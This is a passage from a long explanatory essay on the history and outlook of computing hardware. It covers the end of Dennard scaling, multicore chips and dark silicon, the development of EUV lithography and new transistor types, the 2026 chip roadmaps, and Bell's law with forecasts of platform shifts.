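or 1.43 for *k* = 1.4. Heat would have risen by 43% per generation even if voltage had fallen exactly as Dennard prescribed. Horowitz and colleagues report that power per area in fact rose 30-fold.

Intel's designs gained speed partly by using more power. After removing the effect of better transistors, the National Research Council finds that the Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as the much older i486 but consumed 23 times the power. Air cooling can handle about 130 watts per processor, and by the early 2000s the fastest chips were approaching that limit. The part of the growth in speed that came from increasing power would therefore have ended soon, whatever happened to voltage.

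### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold there is an energy barrier in the channel, but heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross it, so a little current leaks through a transistor that is off. The National Research Council's rule of thumb is that leakage increases tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold:

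leakage = *I*₀ × 10^(−*V*ₜ / 100 mV)

Here *V*ₜ is the threshold voltage and *I*₀ is about 1 microampere per micrometre of transistor width. Suppose a chip has 100 million transistors, each a micrometre wide. With a threshold of 800 millivolts, which was once normal, they leak 1 microampere in total. At 200 millivolts they leak 1 ampere, and at 100 millivolts 10 amperes. For decades engineers could lower the threshold without noticing the leakage because it started out so small.

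The spread of electron energies depends on temperature, so shrinking transistors does not reduce it. Dennard and colleagues wrote in 1974 that behaviour below the threshold "does not scale as desired". They were mainly worried about memory chips, which lose stored charge through leakage. According to a forum comment titled *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, Dennard and two co-authors returned to the problem in a 1995 paper with guidelines for the years up to 2004. The commenter argues that the industry knew about the limit long before it mattered, but could not know whether somebody would find a way around it.

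Lowering the supply voltage alone saves energy but slows the chip, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage. Lowering the threshold as well preserves speed but increases leakage, so designers have to balance the two effects. Horowitz and colleagues put the best balance at the point where leakage uses about 30% as much power as switching. Up to that point, engineers increased leakage on purpose because a lower threshold saved more energy than it wasted. Dennard, Cai and Kumar judged that fast processors had reached the balance at the 90 nm generation, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts.

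The insulator under the gate had also become so thin that electrons passed through it. From 2007, chipmakers reduced this leakage by changing the insulator's material. This let them keep shrinking transistors, but voltages did not fall as they had before.

With voltage fixed, the energy per switch falls only as fast as the capacitance, to 1/*k*. If clock speed still rises by *k*, each transistor uses as much power as before, and there are *k*² as many of them:

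| Quantity | Voltage falls by *k* | At *k* = 1.4 | Voltage fixed | At *k* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/*k* | 0.71 | 1/*k* | 0.71 |
| Energy per switch | 1/*k*³ | 0.36 | 1/*k* | 0.71 |
| Clock speed | *k* | 1.4 | *k* | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 1/*k*² | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| Transistors per area | *k*² | 1.96 | *k*² | 1.96 |
| Power per area | 1 | 1 | *k*² | 1.96 |

Density and power per area both double each generation. Dennard, Cai and Kumar projected a fourfold rise in power per area over two generations, which would take a 100-watt chip to 400 watts. Even if the clock speed is frozen, power per area still grows by a factor of *k*, or 40%, per generation.

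### From faster clocks to more cores

In 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas and Jayhawk, two processors it was developing for even higher clock speeds. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) attributes the decision to the limit on power. KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall* adds that the Pentium 4's long pipeline had made Intel's designs unusually dependent on rising clock speeds, and that Intel engineer Shekhar Borkar had published a warning in 1999 about the problems of further scaling.

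Writers date the end of Dennard scaling anywhere from 2004 to 2006, partly because voltage stopped falling before clock speeds stopped rising. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) says clock speeds have been stuck near 4 GHz since about 2005. Sarah Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, says they have been flat since 2004 and blames gates only one molecule wide. But gates on a "5 nm" chip are still about 18 nm long, and power limits explain the plateau much better.

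Chipmakers used the extra transistors for more cores instead. A core is a complete processor, and a multicore chip has several. The National Research Council reports that in Intel's designs, power rose with performance to the power of 1.73, excluding improvements in transistors. A core designed to be half as fast would therefore need only 30% of the power, so two of them can do the same total work for 60% of the power. If two slower cores together use as much power as the original, they can do about a third more work. Each core's internal wires are also short, which reduces wire delays.

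Some researchers had argued for multicore chips since the mid-1990s, roughly ten years before the industry needed a replacement for faster clocks, but few people took notice while single processors were improving by 50% a year. Slides for a talk by Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), show that Intel's desktop chips went from two cores around 2005 to four and then six around 2010. Doubling every two years would have produced about eleven cores by 2010.

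### Amdahl's law

Extra cores help only if programmers can divide the work among them. Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the largest possible gain. If a fraction *f* of a program's running time can go to *N* cores at once and the rest has to run on one, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*N*)

Suppose a program takes 100 minutes on one core, and programmers can divide 90 minutes of that evenly among 64 cores. The divided part takes 1.4 minutes and the rest still takes 10, so the program finishes in 11.4 minutes, 8.8 times as fast as on one core. Even with a million cores it would take just over 10 minutes. If only one minute had to run on a single core, the program would finish in about 2.5 minutes on 64 cores, 39 times as fast as on one.

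Work that splits into many independent pieces therefore gained the most from multicore chips. A web server can answer thousands of visitors separately, and a graphics program can calculate many points of an image at once. Most of the arithmetic in neural networks can also be done in parallel. A program in which each step needs the previous result gained almost nothing, and its users no longer got the yearly improvement they were used to. The limit is less severe when people use extra cores for bigger jobs, such as producing a more detailed image, because the part of the job that can be divided often grows faster than the rest.

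### Dark silicon

More cores also use more power. *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* estimates how much this would limit multicore chips over the next five process generations. Dark silicon is the part of a chip that has to stay off because there is not enough power to run the whole chip, as the study's lead author explained in MIRI's *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013).

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues combined three models. The first forecast the speed and power of future transistors, using either the industry's roadmap or a more cautious set of figures. On the roadmap's figures, each generation would be 31% faster and use 35% less power. On the cautious ones it would be 6% faster and use 23% less. The second model gave the smallest area *A*(*q*) and the least power *P*(*q*) that a core needs to reach a speed *q*, based on data from real processors. The third used these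 values to work out how many cores a chip could run:

*N* = the smaller of (available area / *A*(*q*)) and (available power / *P*(*q*))

The cores shared 111 square millimetres of area and 125 watts of power. If they reached the power limit first, the remaining area was dark. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues then searched for the fastest design for each of twelve parallel test programs, in which the fraction *f* ranged from 0.75 to 0.9999.

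On the roadmap's figures, 21% of the chip would be dark at the "22 nm" generation and more than half at "8 nm", scheduled for 2024 on the roadmap. At 8 nm, the best designs would be on average 7.9 times as fast as a four-core chip at 45 nm, whereas doubling performance with each generation would have made them 32 times as fast. That is about a fourfold shortfall. The paper's "nearly 24-fold gap" is the difference between the two numbers, not their ratio. On the cautious figures, which the researchers considered more realistic, the gain was only 3.7-fold.

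Power was only one of the causes. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave the chip practically unlimited power, eight of the twelve programs still ran no more than ten times as fast, because too much of their work could not be divided among cores. By contrast, the best "8 nm" design for ray tracing, a graphics program that calculates the paths of light in an image, had 4,864 cores, and only 8% of the chip was dark.

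The study was right that power would limit multicore chips, but designers found better options than leaving cores off. Hennessy (2020) gives the example of a 24-core Intel processor from the "14 nm" generation. A single core can run at 3.4 GHz, but with all 24 active the chip runs at 2.2 GHz to stay within 165 watts. Hennessy estimates that running them all at 3.4 GHz would take 255 watts. This is probably too low, because it assumes that power rises in proportion to clock speed, and faster clocks usually also need a higher voltage. Even by this estimate, 165 watts would be enough for only 15 cores at full speed, and Intel slowed all 24 down instead of turning the rest off.

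Designers also fill the spare area with circuits for particular tasks and switch each one on only when a program needs it. *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024) reports that the number of these circuits per chip has risen steadily. The dark fraction is therefore hard to compare with the forecast, which was for a chip full of general-purpose cores with a fixed power budget.

The study was too pessimistic about timing. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues thought the "multicore era" could end in 2014, at the "16 nm" generation, after only nine years. They also warned that Moore's law might end within three to five years, because chipmakers would not pay for new generations whose transistors they could not use. But Intel built its 24-core chip at about the generation where they had expected multicore scaling to stop, and the industry kept investing in smaller transistors.

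### Transistor counts after the plateau

The Cell processor in Sony's PlayStation 3 had 234 million transistors in 2006, according to the Computer History Museum. In the early 2020s, Kressel's *The end of Moore's Law?* gave a figure of 16 billion for a chip not much larger than a thumbnail. That is a 68-fold increase, or about six doublings in some fifteen years, although the two chips had different purposes. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that transistor counts could not have grown for so many decades without Dennard scaling, because the chips would have melted. This argument is convincing for the years before 2005. Since then, counts have kept rising without Dennard scaling because designers slowed the clocks and switched off idle parts of the chip.

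Growth in density has since weakened too, though almost twenty years after clock speeds stalled. According to *the pace of progress 4 years later*, TSMC's "3 nm" generation of 2023 increased density by only about 35%, where a full generation used to bring 100%. Someone in 2004 who assumed that transistor counts and clock speeds would both double every two years would have overestimated the transistor count of a chip in the early 2020s by a factor of perhaps two or three. They would also have predicted a clock speed of about 1,000 GHz in 2020, which is about 250 times the actual speed.

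## Extreme ultraviolet lithography: from laboratory to factory

After clock speeds stalled, transistor counts kept rising because chipmakers found ways to print smaller features. Their newest method is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. A researcher in Japan first printed a pattern with similar light in 1985, and the first phone with an EUV-printed chip went on sale 34 years later, in 2019. That is slightly longer than the 7 to 30 years that observers give for technology cycles. New types of transistor have moved from the laboratory to the factory faster, though how much faster depends on which laboratory result counts as the start.

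### Why wavelength limits the size of features

To print one layer of a chip, a lithography machine projects a shrunken image of the mask onto a small rectangle of the wafer, then moves to the next. The light changes parts of the wafer's light-sensitive coating, or resist. A chemical washes those parts away, and the factory etches or fills the gaps. An advanced chip needs dozens of layers, each aligned with the ones below to within a few nanometres.

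Light spreads out when it passes through a pattern, and it spreads more widely if the pattern is finer. If too much of it misses the lens, the image loses its detail. The Rayleigh formula gives the limit:

smallest feature = *k*₁ × *λ* / *NA*

Here *λ* is the wavelength, and the numerical aperture *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the machine focuses on the wafer. The factor *k*₁ covers everything else, including the resist and the mask. It cannot go below 0.25 for evenly spaced lines, and 0.3 is about as low as factories get. The best machines for 193 nm laser light have water between the lens and the wafer, which raises *NA* to 1.35. Standard EUV machines have an *NA* of 0.33.

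193 nm light: 0.3 × 193 / 1.35 = 43 nm

13.5 nm light: 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 12 nm

The most closely spaced wires on a "5 nm" chip repeat every 30 nm, so each wire and each gap is about 15 nm wide. An EUV machine can print them in one exposure. With 193 nm light, chipmakers need several rounds of printing and etching to make the same layer, and each round adds cost and a chance of misalignment.

Earlier changes in wavelength were much smaller than the move to EUV. The industry used 436 nm light when ASML, the Dutch company that makes all EUV machines, started in 1984, and later moved to 365 nm, according to the company's own history, *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022). Lasers then brought the wavelength down to 248 nm and later 193 nm. None of these steps shortened it by more than a third, while the step to 13.5 nm shortened it by 93%. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the new machines needed a vacuum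 inside and mirrors instead of lenses.

### Thirty-four years of development

Hiroo Kinoshita, who worked at the Japanese telephone company NTT, came to EUV from X-ray lithography. According to Bits&Chips, the mask in that method sits just above the wafer and the pattern transfers at its original size, so the mask's features have to be as small as the chip's. Kinoshita wanted to shrink the image with mirrors, but ordinary mirrors hardly reflect X-rays. Colleagues at NTT had learned to stack very thin films of tungsten and carbon. Each boundary between films reflects a little light, and with the right spacing the reflections add up.

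In *History of extreme ultraviolet lithography*, Kinoshita (2005) recalled printing a pattern of lines in 1985 and reporting it in 1986 to an audience that took it for "a big fish story". The features were 4 micrometres wide, according to Naulleau (2019) in *EUV Lithography*, not much finer than the 5-micrometre lines chipmakers had printed with ordinary light in 1975. A group at AT&T printed 50 nm features in 1990. By then it was clear that extreme ultraviolet light could print fine patterns, but nobody could yet print them accurately over a whole chip or fast enough to make money.

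The accuracy of extreme ultraviolet lithography depended on its mirrors, whose curved surfaces had to be shaped to within 0.5 nm. Around 1990 the best manufacturers could shape them only to within about 8 nm. Polishers could correct only the errors they could measure, so they first needed new measuring instruments. Polishers reduced the error to between 1.5 and 1.8 nm in 1993 and to 0.3 nm in 2000.

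The number of wafers an EUV machine could process per hour depended on the power of its light source. Even a good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections (0.7^10). In 2005 Kinoshita put the power of existing sources at about 10 watts and the power needed for 100 wafers an hour at 115 watts. The source that ASML eventually used fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second, hitting each one twice. The tin turns into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and gives off EUV light. Hofman reports that this source reached 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour. Each wafer therefore took about 1.7 times as much source power as planned in 2005.

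Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, predicted volume production in 2006. The industry roadmap that Kinoshita cited in 2005 gave 2009. Kinoshita, Watanabe and Harada (2015), in *Development of element technologies for EUVL*, expected volume production of memory chips in 2016. The first product was a Samsung phone in 2019, so the 2005 forecast was ten years too early and the 2015 forecast at least three. The experts had solved the problem that worried them most, which in 2005 was the mirrors, but underestimated the next one.

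EUV took years to reach factory production after the first machines worked. ASML delivered a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010 and its first production model in 2013. Benschop attributes the delay partly to slow machines and partly to the chipmakers' own research, which took one or two process generations. Chipmakers needed new masks, resists and design software, and a change in one often required changes in the others.

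Several organisations shared the cost of this work. NTT funded the first experiments. The US Department of Energy began paying for research at national laboratories in 1993, and a few years later Intel and other chipmakers formed a company, EUV LLC, to continue it. Japan and Europe started research consortia in 1998. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to support ASML's research for five years and bought shares in the company. Hofman says the whole effort cost billions but doesn't give a total.

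### Fin-shaped and gate-all-around transistors

Transistors have changed shape twice since Kinoshita's first experiments. In the older, flat type, the gate lies on top of the channel. As channels got shorter, the voltage between their two ends began to pull current through the silicon beneath, where the gate couldn't stop it, so the transistor never turned off completely. In a fin transistor, or FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin, and the gate covers three of its sides. Intel's first fins were 8 nm wide and 34 nm high, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

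In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate covers the last side of the channel too. Current versions have a stack of thin horizontal silicon sheets with the gate wrapped around each one. *The Last Silicon Transistor* (Ye, Ernst and Khare, 2019) describes another advantage, which is that designers can make the sheets wide for more current or narrow to save power. Fins all have to be about the same height, so getting more current means adding a whole fin.

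How long the FinFET took to get from invention to production depends on who is credited with inventing it. Researchers at Hitachi demonstrated a fin-shaped transistor in 1989, according to the IEEE, the engineers' professional association. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, developed and named the FinFET between 1996 and 1998 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. O'Reagan and Fleming interviewed the inventors and got different accounts of its origin (*The FinFET Breakthrough and Networks of Innovation in the Semiconductor Industry, 1980–2005*, 2018). Chenming Hu, who led the Berkeley team, remembered sketching the idea on a long flight without relying on the Japanese work. Several colleagues credited Digh Hisamoto of Hitachi, who later joined them at Berkeley. Intel announced its version in May 2011, with volume production due by the end of that year (Rhodes,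 *Radical new Intel transistor based on UC Berkeley's FinFET*, 2011).

The starting date of gate-all-around transistors is equally uncertain. Researchers built the first silicon one in 1990, but later designs used narrow wires that carried too little current. In 2006, engineers at CEA-Leti, a French laboratory, stacked sheets instead of wires. Samsung began production in June 2022, and TSMC followed in the last quarter of 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025).

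| Technology | First working version | Version close to the final design | First production | Lead time from each start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 1985 | 1990 (50 nm pattern) | 2019 | 34 or 29 years |
| Fin-shaped transistor | 1989 | 1998 (Berkeley) | 2011 | 22 or 13 years |
| Gate-all-around transistor | 1990 | 2006 (stacked sheets) | 2022 | 32 or 16 years |

The gate-all-around transistor took almost as long as EUV to get from its first working version to factories. The transistors look much faster only if the count starts from a version close to the final design. A later starting date makes EUV look faster too. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, counts about ten years from the 2010 prototype to use in factories. Still, the later starting dates probably reflect a real difference, because factories could make new transistors largely with machines they already had,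 while EUV needed a new light source, new optics and a vacuum.

### What is in the pipeline in 2026

Chipmakers now label process generations in ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre, so "A14" follows "2 nm" and stands for 1.4 nm. Like the nanometre labels, these are not measurements.

ASML's newest machines use the same 13.5 nm light but raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. By the Rayleigh formula, with *k*₁ still at 0.3, this shrinks the smallest feature from 12 to 7.4 nm. In 2022 ASML expected chipmakers to use these "High NA" machines in volume production in 2025. Intel had just installed its first one when Cutress saw it in April 2024 (*Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, 2026). In July 2026 Intel was shipping laptop processors with some layers printed on High NA machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*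 (2026). Although these processors show that High NA works in a factory, they don't show that chipmakers need it yet, because Intel can also print those layers on its older EUV machines.

In *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, the analyst Derek Huang (2026) counted ten High NA machines at four customers in September and argued that adoption now depends mostly on cost. One machine sells for about $400 million, according to LaPedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, and TSMC considers that too expensive for now. TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) reports that TSMC will not use High NA even for its 2029 generations. The machines print only half the usual area at once, so for a very large chip, manufacturers have to join two exposures or wait for the bigger masks that ASML (2026) and Intel are promoting.

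A second change is to deliver power from the back of the chip. Power and signals now share the wiring above the transistors. Moving the power lines underneath leaves more room for signals and shortens the current's path. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* predicted that Intel would introduce this in 2024 and TSMC in 2026. Intel cancelled its 2024 generation and introduced the method with the next one in 2025. TSMC has postponed its first version, A16, to 2027. It plans a second, A12, for 2029 (TSMC, 2026).

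After that, chipmakers expect to stack transistors. Logic circuits use transistors in pairs, one turning on when the other turns off, and the two had always sat side by side. Intel put one on top of the other in December 2020, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Intel’s Stacked Nanosheet Transistors Could Be the Next Step in Moore’s Law*. Imec, a Belgian research centre that develops processes with the main chipmakers, had a working version with a contact from the back in 2024, according to its *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*. In June 2026 Samsung presented stacked transistors with gates only 42 nm apart, which the VLSI Symposium's *2026 IEEE Symposium on VLSI Technology Images and Captions* lists as a first. Imec plans the same spacing for factories in 2033.

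IBM announced a stacked design called the nanostack in the same month. It bonds two wafers so that each layer of transistors can use the material that suits it best. IBM (2026) puts the density at nearly 100 billion transistors on a fingernail-sized chip, almost twice that of its "2 nm" prototype of 2021. The company demonstrated the bonding and a working inverter, one of the simplest logic circuits, but the 50% gain in speed, or 70% in energy efficiency, is a projection. IBM's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* also estimates that an AI chip of this kind could do six times as many operations per second as today's. Twice as many transistors running 50% faster would give only three times as many, so the estimate must rely on other improvements or on a comparison with older chips.

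IBM hopes the nanostack will enter production in as little as five years. It unveiled its stacked-sheet transistor in 2015, seven years before Samsung began making that type, and its "2 nm" prototype more than four years before TSMC began producing its generation of the same name. Similar delays would put the nanostack in factories between 2030 and 2033. Manufacturers would first have to align and bond wafers very precisely at high volume, without damaging the lower transistors with heat.

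The most detailed timetable is imec's, which Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* sets out. Designers assemble chips from standard cells, small ready-made groups of transistors. Multiplying the height of a cell by the distance between gates gives a measure of the area that logic takes up:

| Generation | Expected | Gate spacing | Cell height | Area, "2 nm" = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
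| 2 nm | in production | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 0.82 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 0.65 |
| A7 (stacked transistors) | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 0.53 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 0.42 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 0.31 |

Gate spacing hardly changes after 2030, and most of the reduction in area comes from shorter cells. By these figures, density rises only 3.25-fold from late 2025 to 2038, doubling about every seven and a half years, though Tom's Hardware concludes that Moore's law is still alive. Even that rate may be optimistic, since an earlier imec roadmap showed a 0.2 nm generation by 2036 and the new one reaches only 0.3 nm in 2038. Wccftech describes another version of the roadmap, with stacked transistors in 2034 and the 0.3 nm generation in 2040.

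### Manufacturing methods of the mid-2030s

If the lead times of 22 to 34 years hold, a method that enters production in 2035 first worked in a laboratory between 2001 and 2013. A version close to the final design, with lead times of 13 to 29 years, would date from between 2006 and 2022. Stacked transistors would just fit, because Intel demonstrated them in 2020 and imec expects them in 2033. The FinFET also took 13 years to get from Berkeley to Intel. High NA machines, power from the back and stacked sheets are already in factories. Lithography in 2035 will almost certainly still use 13.5 nm light, because a new wavelength would need new sources and mirrors and no manufacturer has one on its roadmap. Transistors with channels only a few atoms thick are less likely by then. Imec has made them on full-sized wafers, but Wccftech's version of the roadmap puts them in the 2040s.

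In the past, forecasters could have anticipated later chip technologies by looking in laboratories. The fin-shaped transistor, the gate-all-around transistor and EUV all existed in rough form by 1990. Yet in 1996 the *Wall Street Journal* quoted a Fujitsu researcher who expected no new silicon devices after 2004, and O'Reagan and Fleming note that the 1998 industry roadmap had no known solutions for the years after 2002.

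A forecaster in 1996 would also have found methods that later failed. Researchers worked on X-ray lithography from the early 1980s until about 2000 without getting it into commercial production, and electron and ion beams also lost to EUV. A survey of laboratories is therefore better for ruling methods out than for picking the winner. The lead times in the table also come from only three technologies, all of which succeeded.

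### Whether AI could shorten the lead times

Demand for AI chips has brought a lot of money into the industry. ASML (2026) expects sales of €43 to 45 billion this year, and TechNode (2026) reports that TSMC is adding advanced capacity twice as fast as before, with five "2 nm" factories starting up in 2026. Most of this money pays for more factories that use existing technology. More money for research should help too, although each doubling of density already takes many more researchers than it used to. The money would most clearly help methods that work but cost too much. If AI companies will pay more for denser chips, TSMC could adopt High NA earlier than it now plans.

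High NA is the best recent example of a fast move from laboratory to factory. Imec says it was developed "at record pace" in a joint laboratory with ASML, and Intel went from the first installation to shipping chips in little more than two years. The first EUV machines took nine years to get from a customer's laboratory to a product. But High NA builds on the light source, vacuum system and resists that took up most of those nine years, so it is weak evidence of how fast an entirely new method could make the same move.

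AI-assisted research could shorten development more than extra funding could. EUV lost years to problems in measurement, materials and plasma physics, and better simulations and a faster search for solutions would have helped with these. It took 25 years to get from the first pattern to the pre-production machine of 2010, and nine more to reach a product. If AI had halved the first stage and left the second unchanged, the lead time would have been about 21 years instead of 34. AI could also shorten the second stage by learning more from each test wafer, but engineers would still have to build the machines and run the wafers through a factory. Chip design has no such stage, so AI can speed it up more easily.

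Stacked transistors have less to gain from AI because much of their laboratory work is done. AI could help more with methods that nobody has demonstrated yet, but one of those could reach factories by 2035 only if both the laboratory and factory stages became several times shorter. If that were happening, chipmakers would probably start moving their announced dates earlier. In April 2026, TSMC instead delayed A16 by a year, even as it doubled the pace of its expansion.

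## Mainframe to smartphone: a new kind of computer every decade

Cheaper transistors improved existing computers and let manufacturers build smaller ones for people who could not afford a computer before. Gordon Bell, who designed minicomputers at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), argued that a new and cheaper kind of computer appears about once a decade, a pattern known as Bell's law. Technology analysts now claim more broadly that a "platform shift" reshapes the industry every 10 to 15 years, and that generative AI is the latest one.

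### Computer classes and how they form

*Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* defines a computer class as a set of computers in one price range that share a programming environment, a network and a user interface. Each class supports its own industry, from component makers to software companies. Personal computers (PCs) from rival companies belong to the same class, but phones are a separate class because they cost less and people use them differently.

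When components get cheaper, a manufacturer can sell a faster computer at the same price, or a smaller, cheaper one with the same performance, which may start a new class of computers. It can also put more components into one machine than anyone has before and charge more for it, as supercomputer makers do.

Bell assumes that component density rises a hundredfold per decade, doubling every 18 months. At Moore's two-year pace it rises 32-fold, but the slower pace makes little difference to the price of a small computer. Suppose a computer costs $100,000, of which $80,000 is for chips and $20,000 for the case, power supply and other parts. Ten years later the same chips cost $2,500 if their price has fallen 32-fold, or $800 if it has fallen a hundredfold. If the other parts now cost half as much, the whole computer costs $12,500 or $10,800. Both are close to $10,000, the price after the tenfold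 drop that Bell expects for a new class.

A lower price brings in more buyers, and larger sales reduce costs further. Bell estimates that costs fall by 10 to 15% each time the total number of units doubles. Going from a thousand units to a million is ten doublings, which would cut the cost by 65 to 80%.

Established manufacturers usually choose the first path, which leaves the cheap end of the market to newcomers. In a longer draft of the paper, Bell (2007) explains why with a calculation. Suppose a computer costs 1 unit to buy and 3 units to run and maintain. A new model with twice the performance at the same price gives its owner twice as much computing for each unit of total cost. A model with the old performance at three-quarters of the price gives only 7% more. The technology that doubles performance could instead halve the price, but even then the gain is only 14%. Customers also have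 software and data worth 10 to 100 times as much as the hardware, so they prefer a faster machine that runs their old programs.

A cheaper class of computer can later take over the work of a more expensive one. Microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one chip, replaced the older circuits in minicomputers around 1990 and in mainframes around 1995. Of the 92 companies that had entered the minicomputer business, only IBM and Hewlett-Packard were left by 2000. Bell also held that "generality always wins", meaning that general-purpose computers eventually replace those built for one task. PCs replaced dedicated word processors, for example, but custom AI chips may be an exception.

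### Dates and intervals

The first commercial computer, UNIVAC, reached customers in 1951 and cost $1 million or more. It established the class of mainframes, large computers that a whole organisation shares. In 1965, DEC introduced the $18,000 PDP-8, which Bell calls the first minicomputer. The entry price had fallen more than 50-fold in 14 years, or tenfold every eight years, somewhat faster than Bell's law requires.

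Later classes are harder to date, and the intervals change with the event that one counts:

| Class | Earliest machine | First defining product | Mass sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframe | 1945 (ENIAC) | 1951 (UNIVAC) | 1965 (IBM System/360) |
| Minicomputer | 1961 (DEC PDP-1) | 1965 (DEC PDP-8) | 1970s |
| Personal computer | 1962 (LINC) | 1975 (Altair kit) | 1981 (IBM PC) |
| Smartphone | no single date | early 2000s (BlackBerry, Sidekick) | 2007 (iPhone) |

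The personal computer came ten years after the minicomputer if each class is dated by its first defining product, but only one year after if each is dated by its earliest machine, because researchers built the LINC, a laboratory computer for one person, in 1962. The smartphone came more than 25 years after the personal computer by either of the last two columns. That gap shrinks to about a decade only if the web counts as a class in between. Bell counts it as one, starting in 1994, although people reached the web on computers they already had.

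The choice of classes matters even more than the choice of dates. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, counts three kinds of device in Stratechery's *The Gen AI Bridge to the Future*: mainframes, PCs and smartphones. The analyst Benedict Evans (2026), in *AI eats the world*, adds the web. An obituary of Bell, The Next Platform's *Gordon Bell*, assigns one era to each decade by including minicomputers and cloud computing, in which people rent computing from large data centres. UNIVAC and the iPhone are 56 years apart, which gives these averages:

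| List | Classes up to the smartphone | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stratechery | mainframe, PC, smartphone | 28 years |
| Evans | mainframe, PC, web, smartphone | 19 years |
| Evans's list with minicomputers | mainframe, minicomputer, PC, web, smartphone | 14 years |
| The Next Platform | mainframe, minicomputer, PC, network, cloud, smartphone | 11 years |

Evans gives the interval as 10 to 15 years. His list roughly fits that if mainframes start with the System/360 in 1965, since the next three mass markets follow at intervals of 16, 12 and 14 years. However, people drew up all these lists afterwards, and anyone who expects one era per decade can usually find something important to name each decade after. The evidence for a regular ten-year cycle is therefore weak, though there is much better evidence that cheaper computers repeatedly reached new buyers.

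### Dixon's two phases and his forecast

Chris Dixon, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also put the interval at 10 to 15 years in *What’s Next in Computing?* (2016). He divided each era into two phases. In the gestation phase, the new platform exists but is expensive, incomplete or hard to use. The growth phase starts when one product solves these problems. New applications then attract users, which encourages developers to build more applications.

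Dixon dated the growth phases from the IBM PC in 1981, the Mosaic web browser in 1993, and the iPhone and Android phones in 2007 and 2008. Gestation took about six years for the PC (counting from the Altair), around a decade for the internet and perhaps five years for the smartphone. Bell cites Carver Mead's similar rule that a discovery takes 11 years to get from demonstration to use. These lead times are much shorter than the 13 to 34 years that new transistors and EUV lithography needed. One likely reason is that a new kind of computer can use parts that factories already make. Dixon noted that the drones and virtual reality headsets of 2016 consisted mostly of smartphone components.

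If the pattern held, the next growth phase would start between 2017 and 2023, and the technology behind it would already be in gestation in 2016. Dixon's candidates were self-driving cars, drones, internet-connected household objects, wearable computers, virtual reality, and augmented reality, which overlays images on the user's view. He thought several of them might succeed.

None of these had become the next mass platform by the early 2020s. Pi Capital's *Tech in 2020* (2020) announces a talk in which Evans still listed cars, virtual reality and the smart home as possible future trends. Schrader's *Trends for 2022* (2021) reports that Evans's presentation at the end of 2021 was about cryptocurrency, virtual reality and the metaverse, a proposed network of shared virtual worlds. In December 2024 Thompson thought that wearables were still in their "pre-iPhone era", because watches and earphones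 were accessories to a phone and headsets resembled games consoles. Dixon was also too optimistic about smartphones. He expected 80% of the world's population to have one by 2020, but Pi Capital's figure was 4 billion people, or about half.

OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022, fifteen years after the iPhone and within Dixon's window. In his article, published less than seven years earlier, Dixon described deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as perhaps the most exciting development in software, and said it was improving quickly on graphics chips. But he expected AI to make cars, drones and voice assistants more useful, and thought bots capable of full conversations were a while away.

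Dixon therefore got the timing right and recognised the technology, but was wrong about its role. He deserves limited credit for the timing, because his window was about seven years wide and he allowed that the next era might come late or that mobile might be the last. Bell's forecasts were similarly mixed. He was right that phones would become the world's most common personal computer, but he also expected tens of billions of tiny wireless sensors to form the largest class of all, and nine years later Dixon still placed connected objects in the gestation phase.

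### Thompson's argument that the shifts would end

In *The End of the Beginning* (Stratechery, 2020), Thompson objected to the idea of a recurring cycle. He saw the shifts as steps toward continuous computing. Mainframe users brought a stack of punched cards and waited for the result. PC users could compute whenever they liked, but only at a desk. Phones and cloud computing then let people reach their programs and data anywhere, at any time. That left no further step in the same direction, so he thought there might be no major shift ahead.

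Thompson also expected Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Google to stay dominant, and compared them to the three big American carmakers. Americans founded 233 car companies in the first decade of the twentieth century and 168 in the second, but none in the 1980s. Cars still went on changing where people lived and shopped. In a passage that Thompson quotes, Evans had argued the opposite, pointing out that nobody beat IBM at mainframes or Microsoft at PC software, but users' needs moved elsewhere and each company's dominance lasted only about 20 years.

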